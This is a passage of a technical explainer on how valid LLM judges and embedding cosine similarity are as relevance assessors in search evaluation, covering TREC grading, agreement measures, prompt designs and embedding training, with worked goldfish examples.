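# Language models and embedding similarity as judges of document relevance, and how valid their scores are

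## Relevance judgments and the measures used to check them

A relevance judgment is a decision about how well a document meets the need behind a search query. A document here is any unit of text that a search system returns, from a single passage to a whole web page. Developers of search engines need these judgments to evaluate their rankings, as do developers of AI assistants that look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. People supplied the judgments from the 1950s until a few years ago, but two automatic scorers now do much of that work. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade each document. Cosine similarity compares embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model computes to represent texts, and gives a higher score the more closely the query's vector and the document's vector point in the same direction.

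How far to trust these scores is a measurement question that predates language models. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, have argued for some seventy years over what human relevance judgments measure and how much it matters that people disagree about them, which they do a great deal. A machine that matches the human label three times in four may be doing badly, or about as well as a second human would. We can't tell which without knowing how often humans agree with each other.

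### Relevance and topic

Take the query *do goldfish grow*, which somebody really did type into Bing, and three invented passages:

- A common goldfish can reach about twelve inches in a pond.
- Do goldfish grow? Post your goldfish questions on our forum!
- Tomato seedlings need strong light and a warm windowsill.

Only the pond passage answers the question. The forum post contains every word of the query but doesn't answer it, and the tomato passage is about something else. A person would see this at once, but a scorer that counts shared words would rank the forum post first.

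Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, distinguishes what a document is about, which cataloguers describe, from relevance, which is the concern of retrieval and depends on somebody's need as well as on the document. A page can therefore be on topic and still be useless. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of the query *hubble telescope achievements*, whose author had attached a note asking for scientific achievements. Pages that discuss only the telescope's faults and repairs do not count as relevant, but the query alone does not reveal this.

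Most modern evaluations grade relevance on a scale. The version that recurs in this literature comes from a 2019 evaluation at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, define the grades for passages as follows:

| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | The passage is dedicated to the query and has the exact answer |
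| 2 | Highly relevant | It has some answer, but an unclear or buried one |
| 1 | Related | It seems related but does not answer the query |
| 0 | Irrelevant | It has nothing to do with the query |

On this scale the pond passage earns a 3, the forum post a 1 and the text about tomatoes a 0. A grade of 1 is positive, but it means that the passage does not answer the query. The same evaluation also had a task with whole web pages, where a 1 meant that the page provided some relevant information, though perhaps very little. When researchers collapse the grades into "relevant" and "not relevant", their results therefore depend on which grades they count as relevant.

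Real passages are also less tidy than invented ones. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) reprint a goldfish passage that a TREC assessor graded 3. The passage contains no explicit yes, but explains that living conditions and diet determine a goldfish's size and then lists typical lengths. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new people relabel the 2019 passages and found nine that went from 0 to 3. Some of these never name the thing the query asks about, such as goldfish, and use only "it" or "they". The grade definitions do not settle how to grade such passages. One annotator fills in the missing noun, reasoning that a search system must have returned the passage for a reason, while another holds that a passage has to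 make sense by itself.

### Test collections and pooling

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance labels. Once it exists, anyone can use it to score a new search system with little effort. The system returns a ranked list of documents for each query, and these lists together are called a run.

Labels are the main expense. The 2019 passage collection holds 8.8 million passages, and NIST judged 43 queries, so labelling everything would have meant some 380 million decisions. TREC uses pooling to reduce this number. The organisers merge the top results from every submitted run into one pool per query, have assessors label the pool, and treat every document outside it as not relevant. In 2019 the pools contained the top ten results from each run, plus further candidates that a classifier proposed. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*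 (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent case with 113.5 million passages and 77 runs from 19 teams. Pooling the top 20 results from each run gave an average of 332 passages per query for the 27 queries that people labelled in full. About half of those passages got a 0, and only 27 per query got a 3.

With pooling, a later system gets no credit for relevant documents that no other system found. Slides from the 2020 CLEF conference, a European forum for evaluating search, describe the standard check for this problem, which is to delete the relevant documents that only one team found, score every run again, and see how far that team falls. The slides also describe how, as collections grow, a pool of constant depth fills up with documents that share the query's words, so relevant documents phrased in other ways may never reach an assessor.

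Who assigns the labels also matters. A gold label comes from the person who had the information need. Thomas and colleagues also accept labels as gold in the traditional TREC set-up, where the assessor who labels the documents also wrote the query. The 2019 queries came from Bing's logs, so a NIST assessor had to guess why someone had typed *do goldfish grow*. Crowd workers and LLM judges also have to guess what the searcher wanted.

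### From labels to a score: nDCG

Labels become a score for a ranking through a formula, most often normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Each document contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank, and the sum is the discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), where i is the rank.

nDCG is a ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible ordering of the same documents, and it runs from 0 to 1. nDCG@10 counts only the top ten places.

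Suppose a system returns three documents, which human judges graded 2, 0 and 3 in ranked order. The discounts at ranks 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.585 and 2.

- DCG of this ranking: 2/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.5
- DCG of the ideal order (3, 2, 0): 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26
- nDCG: 3.5 / 4.26 = 0.82

Now let a more generous judge raise the middle document from 0 to 1. The ranking's DCG becomes 4.13, the ideal DCG becomes 4.76, and nDCG rises to 0.87. The system has not changed at all. A rival that put the three documents in perfect order would score 1.00 under either judge, so the generous label has also narrowed the gap between the two systems, from 0.18 to 0.13, while leaving their order alone. This is why an nDCG under one judge is not comparable with an nDCG under another, even when both judges agree on which system is better. (Nor are scores comparable across versions of the formula. Some software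 uses 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, in place of the grade itself, and the original ranking then scores 0.73.)

### Comparing two sets of labels: kappa

The simplest comparison between a machine's labels and a human's is the share on which they agree. It misleads when most documents are irrelevant. Suppose a human and a machine label the same 100 documents:

| | Machine: relevant | Machine: not relevant | Total |
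|---|---|---|---|
| Human: relevant | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Human: not relevant | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The two sets of judgments agree on 75 of the 100 documents, 15 relevant and 60 irrelevant. A machine that called every document irrelevant would have reached higher agreement, 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how often two labellers would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their own usual rates. Here both would say "relevant" in 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of cases and both "not relevant" in 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%, which makes 59% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

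κ = (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.39

The lazy machine gets a kappa of exactly 0. By the usual rule of thumb, kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Older studies often report overlap instead, which is the number of documents both labellers call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. In the table, overlap is 15 out of 40, or 0.38.

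For graded labels, weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between 0 and 3 more heavily than one between 2 and 3. Any form of kappa drops when nearly all items deserve the same grade, because the agreement expected by chance is then high. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built on intelligence reports, three annotators scored the same 100 items. At least two agreed on 99% of the scores and all three on 63%, yet the mean weighted kappa was only 0.24. Most items had earned a 3, and one annotator was consistently stricter than the others. A low kappa can thus reflect the mix of items as much as careless labelling, so it helps to check the distribution of grades before interpreting one.

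### Comparing two rankings of systems: tau

Researchers often care more about which system is better than about individual labels. They rank the systems using each of two sets of labels, then compare the rankings. Kendall's tau measures how well the rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

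Suppose human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D and machine labels rank them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs of systems, five are in the same order in both rankings and one is swapped, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A single swap lowers tau much less when there are more systems. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, and one swap lowers tau by about 0.004.

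Current studies, such as *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), usually report kappa for agreement on labels and tau for agreement on system rankings. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) describe tau's own limitations in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. Tau doesn't account for how far apart two systems were before they swapped places. It also gives a swap between the two best systems the same weight as a swap between the two worst, though someone choosing a system cares mainly about the best ones.

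### How much human judges disagree

The first recorded test of retrieval systems, in the 1950s, stopped because the two groups involved disagreed about which documents were relevant. The groups, which had competing indexing methods, searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests and then judged the results separately. Saracevic recounts that they agreed on only 30.9% of the relevant documents, even after each group had looked at the other's choices.

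Trained assessors who follow common rules agree somewhat more. Thomas and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.52 from labels that a second group of assessors gave to TREC documents. That is a reasonable benchmark for a machine judge on yes-or-no labels, but human kappas vary a lot with the task. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, weighted kappas between human annotators ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Parry and colleagues found much lower agreement when eight retrieval academics relabelled the 2019 passages. Kappa against the original labels was 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades and about 0.3 on two.

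The 2019 queries came with no description of what the searcher wanted, so the annotators imagined different searchers. For *types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy*, one pictured the worried sibling of a patient. The other pictured someone who already knew the medical definitions and wanted only the link between the two conditions, so that annotator rejected nearly everything. Individual judges are not fully consistent either. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges who saw two near-identical documents for the same information need gave them the same label only 76 to 85% of the time.

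Disagreement between assessors mostly does not carry through to the comparison of systems, so test collections remain usable. The classic evidence is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, a 2000 NIST study by Voorhees. For each of 49 queries, two further assessors relabelled a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents that the query's author had already judged. Overlap with the author was 0.42 for one set of new labels and 0.49 for the other. These figures overstate agreement because the sample was unusually rich in relevant documents. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool. Voorhees then ranked 33 systems under different mixtures of the labels. NIST gives the mean tau between the rankings as 0.938, which is about 16 swapped pairs in 528. Parry and colleagues obtained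 a tau of about 0.9 on the 2019 data, despite their very low kappas.

### Why label errors can cancel out

A system's score is an average over dozens of queries, and all systems are scored with the same labels, so a strict assessor lowers every system's score. Suppose an assessor gives no credit to the passage that refers to a goldfish as "it". Every system that returned the passage loses the same grade, so the comparison among them hardly changes. If only one system returned it, that system loses ground, but only on one query in 43, and a different error will probably favour it on another query.

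The argument holds only if the errors are unrelated to which system returned the document. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* tests this by simulating second assessors on the data from Voorhees's study. One version flipped labels at the same rate for every document. Systems' scores fell to half their true level or less, but the ranking held up well, with a tau of about 0.92. In a more realistic version, the chance of a flip depended on how highly the systems as a group had ranked the document. The scores were then nearly right, but tau dropped to about 0.87 because the errors were now linked to the systems. Documents that many similar systems returned were more likely to count as relevant, so similar systems rose in the ranking and unusual ones fell. An automatic judge that favors certain kinds of documents could cause the same problem on a larger scale.

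Averaging has other limits. Saracevic reviewed seven experiments on the question, which he believed were the only ones, and found that rankings on individual queries change with the assessor. The order of systems also changes when only highly relevant documents count. In the relabelling by Parry and colleagues, systems built on large language models or trained to imitate them changed rank the most.

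### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. For example, a judge that counts how many of the query's words occur in a passage will always score the forum post three out of three and the pond passage one out of three on *do goldfish grow*. This judge is perfectly reliable, but its scores are a very poor measure of relevance. A judge cannot be valid without being reliable, because grades that change at random from one run to the next cannot reflect relevance.

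Kappa and tau measure agreement between two sources, which does not by itself establish that either is valid. Neither measure shows whether a machine or a crowd worker was wrong when they disagree, and the two may share a mistake when they agree. Thomas and colleagues describe how a relevance score could match users' clicks only because both respond to key terms in a page's title. Agreement is evidence of validity to the extent that one of the two sources is valid, which is why researchers collect gold labels.

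Their best example of an invalid test misleading researchers comes from TREC itself. Several teams in its early web evaluations tried using the links between pages to improve their rankings, and concluded that links did not help and probably hurt. Links are extremely useful in web search, but TREC's tasks and relevance criteria at the time did not resemble what people do on the web. Measuring agreement among its assessors would not have revealed this mismatch, however much they agreed.

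## How a language model is asked to judge relevance

An LLM judge has only its training and its prompt to rely on. The prompt replaces the guidelines, practice sessions and searcher's note that a human assessor might get, so its wording largely determines what the labels mean.

### The parts of a judging prompt

The prompt that Thomas and colleagues published in their study of Bing's labels begins with the task and the grades, which run from 0 to 2. A page gets at least a 1 if you would use anything from it in a report on the topic. Half of the prompt variants they tried also tell the model that it is a "search quality rater". Google uses this phrase in its public rating guidelines, which are more than 170 pages long, so the phrase can point the model to a great deal of text about what makes a good search result.

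The prompt next contains the query and, optionally, a fuller description of the need. For *hubble telescope achievements*, this description would include the note that repairs do not count. The prompt then includes the text of the page, followed by step-by-step instructions to consider the intent, score how well the page matches it, score how trustworthy the page is, and give an overall score. Some variants add a request to simulate five raters, whose scores the researchers average. The model writes all five raters' scores in a single output, so they aren't really independent opinions. The prompt ends with a sample of the output format.

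Microsoft released no software with this study and had used an internal version of GPT-4. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt the labeller as an open tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. (The name stands for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor".) They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely output. Their prompt is shorter than Bing's:

| Part | Content of the UMBRELA prompt, paraphrased |
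|---|---|
| Task | Score a passage for a query with a whole number from 0 to 3 |
| Grade definitions | The four TREC definitions, almost word for word |
| Extra grading rule | 1 if the passage is somewhat on the topic, 2 if it has something very important plus extra material, 3 if it is entirely about the topic |
| Material | The query and the passage, with no description of the need |
| Steps | Consider the intent behind the search; rate the match with a likely intent (M); rate trustworthiness (T); weigh these and decide on a final score (O) |
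| Output | The final score in a fixed format, with no reasoning |

The extra grading rule conflicts with the definitions above it. The forum post from the goldfish example does not answer *do goldfish grow*, so it is a 1 by the definitions, but it is entirely about goldfish, so the extra rule could make it a 3. Upadhyay and colleagues dropped the rule when TREC adopted UMBRELA for its 2024 evaluation of RAG. They also loosened the grades for both the assessors and the model, so that a passage with only part of an answer can earn a 3 if it is dedicated to the query. A grade of 3 therefore has a slightly different meaning in 2024 than in 2019.

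The prompt lists the steps but allows no written reasoning, so a model that does no hidden reasoning before it answers cannot work through them in text. The prompt also leaves trustworthiness undefined, and readers cannot tell from the final score alone whether trustworthiness affected it.

Longer queries have led to longer prompts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that replaced short queries with "narratives" of two or three sentences, such as one about sport's effects on society. GPT-4.1 models split each narrative into a list of subtopics, which people checked before it was added to the judging prompt. A passage gets a 2 for covering one subtopic in detail, a 3 for covering two or three, and a 4 for covering four or more. Irrelevant material lowers the grade by one, and a lot of it lowers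 the grade by two. The overview's scale for human assessors has no such deduction, so the model and the people used somewhat different rules.

Other prompts ask for finer distinctions. The prompts in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) include a numeric scale on which 0 to 10 means the document is irrelevant or matches the wrong intent, 11 to 30 means it shares the broad topic but is not useful, and 31 to 50 means it provides only background.

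### From the model's output to a label

A language model outputs text, so software has to extract the grade from it. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, ran the unchanged prompt on four other models, and the output formats varied. DeepSeek V3 mostly produced the requested line. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote out every step, Llama-3-8B often listed separate scores for M, T and O with no final line, and the small FLAN-T5-large printed only a digit. One output from Llama-3-8B was just "1: 2", so it was unclear which number was the grade.

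Their parser looks for the requested line, then for a score marked O, then for a number standing alone. If it finds none of these, it records a 0. Since 0 means irrelevant, a formatting error counts against the passage. The two larger models produced no invalid outputs, but 1.6 to 1.9% of Llama-3-8B's outputs were invalid, which would be roughly 150 to 170 of the 9,260 labels on the 2019 TREC collection. Thomas and colleagues instead dropped the 90 outputs out of 96,000 that they could not parse. This keeps false zeros out of a comparison with human labels, although software that later scores a search system may well treat a missing label as a 0.

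Some prompts collect several grades at once to save model calls. *PosIR* (2026), a retrieval benchmark, gives DeepSeek-V3.1 one document and a list of questions, and the model returns an array of grades from 0 to 4 in the same order. If the model left out a grade, every later grade would be matched to the wrong question.

### Finer scores from label probabilities

Before a model prints a grade, it computes how likely each possible grade is. Printing only the likeliest one throws the rest away. If sⱼ is the log-likelihood that the model assigns to grade j, the probabilities and the resulting score, called expected relevance, are:

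pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)

expected relevance = Σⱼ pⱼ × j

Suppose a model assigns the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.25 for one passage and 0.10, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.05 for another. It would print a 2 for both. Their expected relevance is 2.05 and 1.50, which breaks the tie without extra calls to the model.

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a 2024 study with the older open model FLAN-UL2, which reordered the top 100 results of a keyword search on eight test collections. Ranking by expected relevance gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.436 with two labels, 0.474 with three and 0.480 with four. Ranking by the printed labels gave lower scores, 0.440 with three and 0.437 with four. On a collection about COVID-19, the model printed the lowest grade for 4,793 of 5,000 pairs, so nearly all of them were tied. Very fine scales did not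 help. In the 2024 study, a different model scored 0.502 with a scale from 0 to 4 and 0.475 with one from 0 to 10.

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe introduced "decision models" with one called Jev. These models return a probability for each option instead of generating text, so their output needs no parsing. Using three labels instead of two helps these models little. Perplexity's open model rose from 0.542 to 0.548, and Jev fell from 0.528 to 0.520. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) used Jev to label four collections, giving it each collection's own grade names as options. On the two collections labelled only by experts, Jev chose the reference grade for 54.8% and 64.9% of pairs.

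Such a probability is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a person would call the passage relevant. Zhuang and colleagues found that, of the passages from TREC's 2021 evaluation to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9, human assessors had judged only 66% relevant.

### Yes or no, grades and pairs

A judge can also answer yes or no instead of giving a grade. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, used an existing yes-or-no prompt that casts the model as a TREC assessor, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) has a yes-or-no version of the UMBRELA prompt. With grades, a researcher can decide afterwards whether a 1 counts as relevant, but a yes-or-no answer already has a cutoff built in, and changing it requires running the judge again.

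In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a query and two passages, and the model picks the more relevant passage instead of assigning absolute grades. Since the order of the passages can affect the choice, Arabzadeh and Clarke ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) follows the same rule. A passage's score is the number of comparisons it wins.

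The three goldfish passages make three pairs, which take six calls. A sensible judge would prefer the pond passage to both others and the forum post to the tomato passage, giving scores of 2, 1 and 0, which is the right order. But pairwise scores can't show whether the top passage answers the query. Without the pond passage, the forum post would rank first with the only win, although neither remaining passage answers the query.

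### Separate criteria

A single grade also hides its reasons. In a further paper, Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, split relevance into four criteria and used a separate call to grade each from 0 to 3:

- exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query
- coverage: how much of the passage deals with the query and related topics
- topicality: whether the passage is about the subject of the whole query, rather than one word of it
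- contextual fit: whether it gives useful background

A fifth call gives the model the query, the passage and the four grades, and the model returns the final label. A simpler version skips this call and adds up the grades. A sum of 10 to 12 becomes a label of 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0.

One of their examples is the query *do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?* A passage about overcooked tails turning chewy got 1 for exactness and 2 for everything else. A passage in which a chef recommends the knuckle meat got 2 for topicality and 1 for everything else. The final labels were 2 and 1, which matched the human assessor's, and summing the grades (7 and 5) gives the same labels. Neither passage mentions the lobster's size. The exactness grades reflect this, but the first passage's final label of 2 does not. The model supplied only the numbers, and the researchers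 wrote the explanations printed beside the grades.

With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the five-call version reproduced the human ranking of systems with a tau of 0.952 on TREC's 2023 data, 0.871 on 2020 and 0.871 on 2019. UMBRELA's single prompt on the same model reached 0.931, 0.870 and 0.894, so the extra calls helped on the 2023 data and hurt on 2019. Individual labels were much less accurate. On the 2023 data, 1,009 of 4,412 labels were at least two grades away from the human label, and 92% of those were too high.

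Farzi and Dietz also tried leaving criteria out, with two Llama models on the three collections. Averaging the six taus they report for each setting gives:

| Criteria used | Calls per passage | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 0.905 |
| All except exactness | 4 | 0.914 |
| Exactness only | 1 | 0.914 |
| Coverage only | 1 | 0.911 |
| Contextual fit only | 1 | 0.908 |
| Topicality only | 1 | 0.888 |

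They call the full set the most reliable because it fell more than 0.025 behind the best setting in only two of twelve comparisons, but exactness alone did so in only one. Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but they give little reason to make five calls if the goal is to rank systems. The clearest result is that topicality alone does worst, as expected if a passage can be on topic without being relevant. Separate criteria are still useful to someone who wants to see why a passage got its label.

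### Lists of facts

Another approach is to list the items a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and check each passage against the list. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared two tools for this. Exam has a model write ten short questions from the query alone and then judge how well a passage answers each one. The passage's score is either the share of questions it answers or, with grades from 1 to 5, the average or highest grade. AutoNuggetizer draws its nuggets from passages already labelled relevant. It keeps up to 20 nuggets, marks each as "vital" or "okay", and records whether a passage supports it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). In one of its scoring formulas, an okay nugget counts half as much as a vital one.

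For *do goldfish grow*, suppose the vital nuggets are that goldfish grow and what length they reach, and the okay nuggets are that living space and diet affect their size. The pond passage fully supports both vital nuggets. Its mention of a pond might earn half a point for living space, and it has nothing on diet:

(1 + 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / (2 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.25 / 3 = 0.75

The forum post and the tomato passage both score 0 against the list of facts, so this method does not distinguish a related passage from an irrelevant one, whereas the TREC scale does. However, the list shows exactly what the pond passage lacks, which a TREC score of 3 does not.

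The number of model calls varies enormously between these forms. The table assumes one judgment per call and a pool of 332 passages for one query, the average for the 27 queries that people labelled in full in TREC's 2024 evaluation:

| Form | Calls per query |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 332 |
| Grades | 332 |
| Four criteria and a final label | 1,660 |
| Exam, ten questions | 3,321 |
| Pairwise, sampled pairs in both orders | up to 4,648 |
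| Pairwise, all pairs in both orders | 109,892 |

The sampled figure follows Arabzadeh and Clarke's scheme, which used fewer than seven comparisons per passage. AutoNuggetizer needs at least one call per passage, plus the calls that build the list and whatever work went into labelling passages beforehand. The number of calls is only a rough guide to running time. Farzi and Dietz found that their five-call method took 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA on Llama-3-8B, but only about 1.3 times as long on FLAN-T5-large.

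### How the forms compare with human labels

Arabzadeh and Clarke tested all of these forms except separate criteria on GPT-4o, using TREC passages from 2019 to 2021 and 200 questions from Yahoo Answers. For each query, they sorted the passages by human grade into best, acceptable and unacceptable, then checked whether the judge ranked pairs from different groups in the same order. Pairwise judging matched the human order for 91% of pairs of a best and an unacceptable passage, compared with 79% for UMBRELA and 77% for AutoNuggetizer with all nuggets counted equally. For pairs of a best and an acceptable passage, pairwise judging still matched the human order 71% of the time. The yes-or-no judge tied on 77% of those pairs because it tended to call both passages relevant.

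They then ranked the systems submitted to TREC. Since the forms produce scores on different scales, they used a measure called compatibility, which depends only on the order that a judge puts the passages in. The table has Kendall's tau between each resulting ranking of systems and the official one, which uses nDCG@10 with human labels:

| Source of judgments | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
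| Human labels | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Yes or no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| UMBRELA grades | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Exam, highest grade | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| AutoNuggetizer, all nuggets | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| Pairwise | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

Human labels score below 1 here because the measure has changed, so their score is the practical maximum. Pairwise judging is best at ordering passages, but on this measure it scores below both yes-or-no labels and grades on two of the three collections.

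The design explains part of this reversal. A test on pairs uses the same question as the pairwise prompt, and it gives a graded judge no credit for a tie, even if both passages deserve a 2. The official ranking comes from human grades, which may favour methods that imitate them, as Arabzadeh and Clarke acknowledge. Even so, the yes-or-no judge does remarkably well given that it can't tell a good passage from the best. Its crude labels affect all systems in much the same way, so the effects largely cancel out in the average. The cheapest forms are therefore hard to beat for ranking systems, but there is more reason to pay for comparisons when the aim is to find out which of two passages is better.

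### Retrieved context and final answers

In their TREC 2025 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation, Upadhyay and colleagues grade the passages a system retrieves separately from the answer it writes. The relevance prompt contains the narrative and a passage, but no answer. To grade an answer, a model checks it against a list of nuggets. A further check, called support, records whether each sentence of the answer is backed fully, partly or not at all by the passage it cites.

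These grades can differ sharply for the same passage. One text on college scholarships, integration and business in sport covers four subtopics of the sports narrative and gets the top grade of 4. It is relevant to what the user wanted to know, but it doesn't support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training.

Other tools grade only the answer. Ragas, a widely used library for evaluating RAG, has a metric called Answer Accuracy, which Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) describe in *Judge's Verdict*. A model receives two prompts, each containing the question, the system's answer and a reference answer, with the order of the two answers swapped. Neither prompt includes the retrieved passages. For each prompt, the model returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. The metric divides both scores by 4 and averages them.

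Suppose an assistant retrieves only the tomato passage for *do goldfish grow*, but replies from its training that goldfish can reach twelve inches. If that matches the reference answer, Answer Accuracy is 1, even though the passage gets a relevance grade of 0 and supports nothing in the reply. If the assistant instead retrieves the pond passage but misreports the length, its retrieval is perfect and only a check on the answer will find the mistake. Answer scores are therefore a poor substitute for relevance labels when the aim is to improve the search. Answer scores also depend on relevance grades in the TREC procedure, which extracts nuggets from passages with a grade of at least 1, so a judge that grades too generously can change what counts as a good answer.

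## What cosine similarity between embeddings measures

An LLM judge reads the query and the document together. Cosine similarity skips that step and compares their embeddings, which usually have several hundred to a few thousand numbers each:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q · d is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. For a query vector (3, 4) and a document vector (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the document vector to (8, 6) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that nearly all leading retrieval models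 scale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

A high cosine indicates a relevant document only if the model has learned to place queries near the documents that answer them, because the formula has no term for relevance.

### Training on matching and non-matching pairs

The training data for a retrieval model consist of queries, each with one or more matching documents. Other documents serve as non-matches, often just the ones that belong to other queries in the same training batch. A common training objective is the InfoNCE loss, which for a query with one matching document d⁺ is:

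loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d) / τ) ]

The sum covers the matching document and all the non-matching ones. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how strongly differences in cosine count. Training adjusts the model to bring the fraction in brackets closer to 1.

Suppose the query is *do goldfish grow* and τ is 0.05. The pond passage, which is the match, has a cosine of 0.70 with the query, the forum post has 0.60 and the tomato passage has 0.10. The fraction is 0.88. The forum post accounts for nearly all of the missing 0.12, so training will mostly push that post away from the query. Without the forum post, the fraction would be above 0.9999 and the model would have almost nothing to learn from this query. A model whose non-matches are mostly random can therefore become very good at recognising topics while getting little practice at telling an answer from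 a page on the same topic.

The loss also does not depend on the overall level of the scores. If all three cosines were 0.20 higher, at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30, the fraction would still be 0.88. Training rewards the model for scoring the match above the other documents for the same query, but no term in the loss requires a relevant document to score 0.8 or any other particular value.

### Why the model encodes query and document separately

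A bi-encoder processes the query and the document separately. In the standard arrangement, described in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the system embeds all documents in advance and stores the vectors in a fixed index. When a query arrives, it embeds only the query and returns the documents with the highest scores.

A model that reads each query and passage together would need 8.8 million passes per query to score every passage in the 2019 TREC collection. A bi-encoder needs those 8.8 million passes only once, plus one pass for each new query. With 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the index takes up about 27 gigabytes, and search software can find the nearest vectors quickly.

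The drawback is that the model has to compress each document into one vector before it sees the query. The vector for the pond passage has to serve people who want to know how big goldfish grow, whether they can live outdoors, and what to put in a garden pond. The model can't go back and check whether any sentence answers the query. Many systems therefore use cosine similarity only to pick candidates, which a slower model then reorders.

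### When rescaling changes the cosine

The best-known theoretical objection to cosine similarity comes from research on recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study linear matrix factorisation, in which a model learns a vector for every user and every item and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Multiplying one dimension of all user vectors by any nonzero number and dividing the same dimension of all item vectors by it changes the cosines but leaves every dot product the same. The two versions of the model therefore make identical predictions, and under one common training objective they score equally well.

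Take a query in place of the user and two documents in place of the items. The rescaling below halves the query's first number and doubles its second, and does the opposite to the documents:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Document A | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Document B | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Dot product with A | 2 | 2 |
| Dot product with B | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine with A | 1.00 | 0.47 |
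| Cosine with B | 0.71 | 0.97 |

A is the better match by cosine in the original version, but B is the better match after rescaling. Steck and colleagues work out an extreme case in which one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and three reasonable rescalings of one trained model gave very different results for which items belonged together.

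The result depends on the training objective. The objective above penalises large values in the product of the two sets of vectors, and rescaling doesn't change that product. A second common objective penalises each set separately and gives unique cosines, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity.

The argument does not carry over directly to a retrieval model trained on cosine. Its loss depends on the cosines, so a rescaling that changes them generally changes the loss too. Steck and colleagues propose training on cosine as one remedy. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because training combines several kinds of penalty in different layers, but they don't prove it. The warning applies most strongly to comparing vectors by cosine when the model was trained on raw dot products.

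### How many sets of documents a vector space can separate

Weller and colleagues ask how many dimensions embedding vectors need so that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. This question applies even to perfectly trained models.

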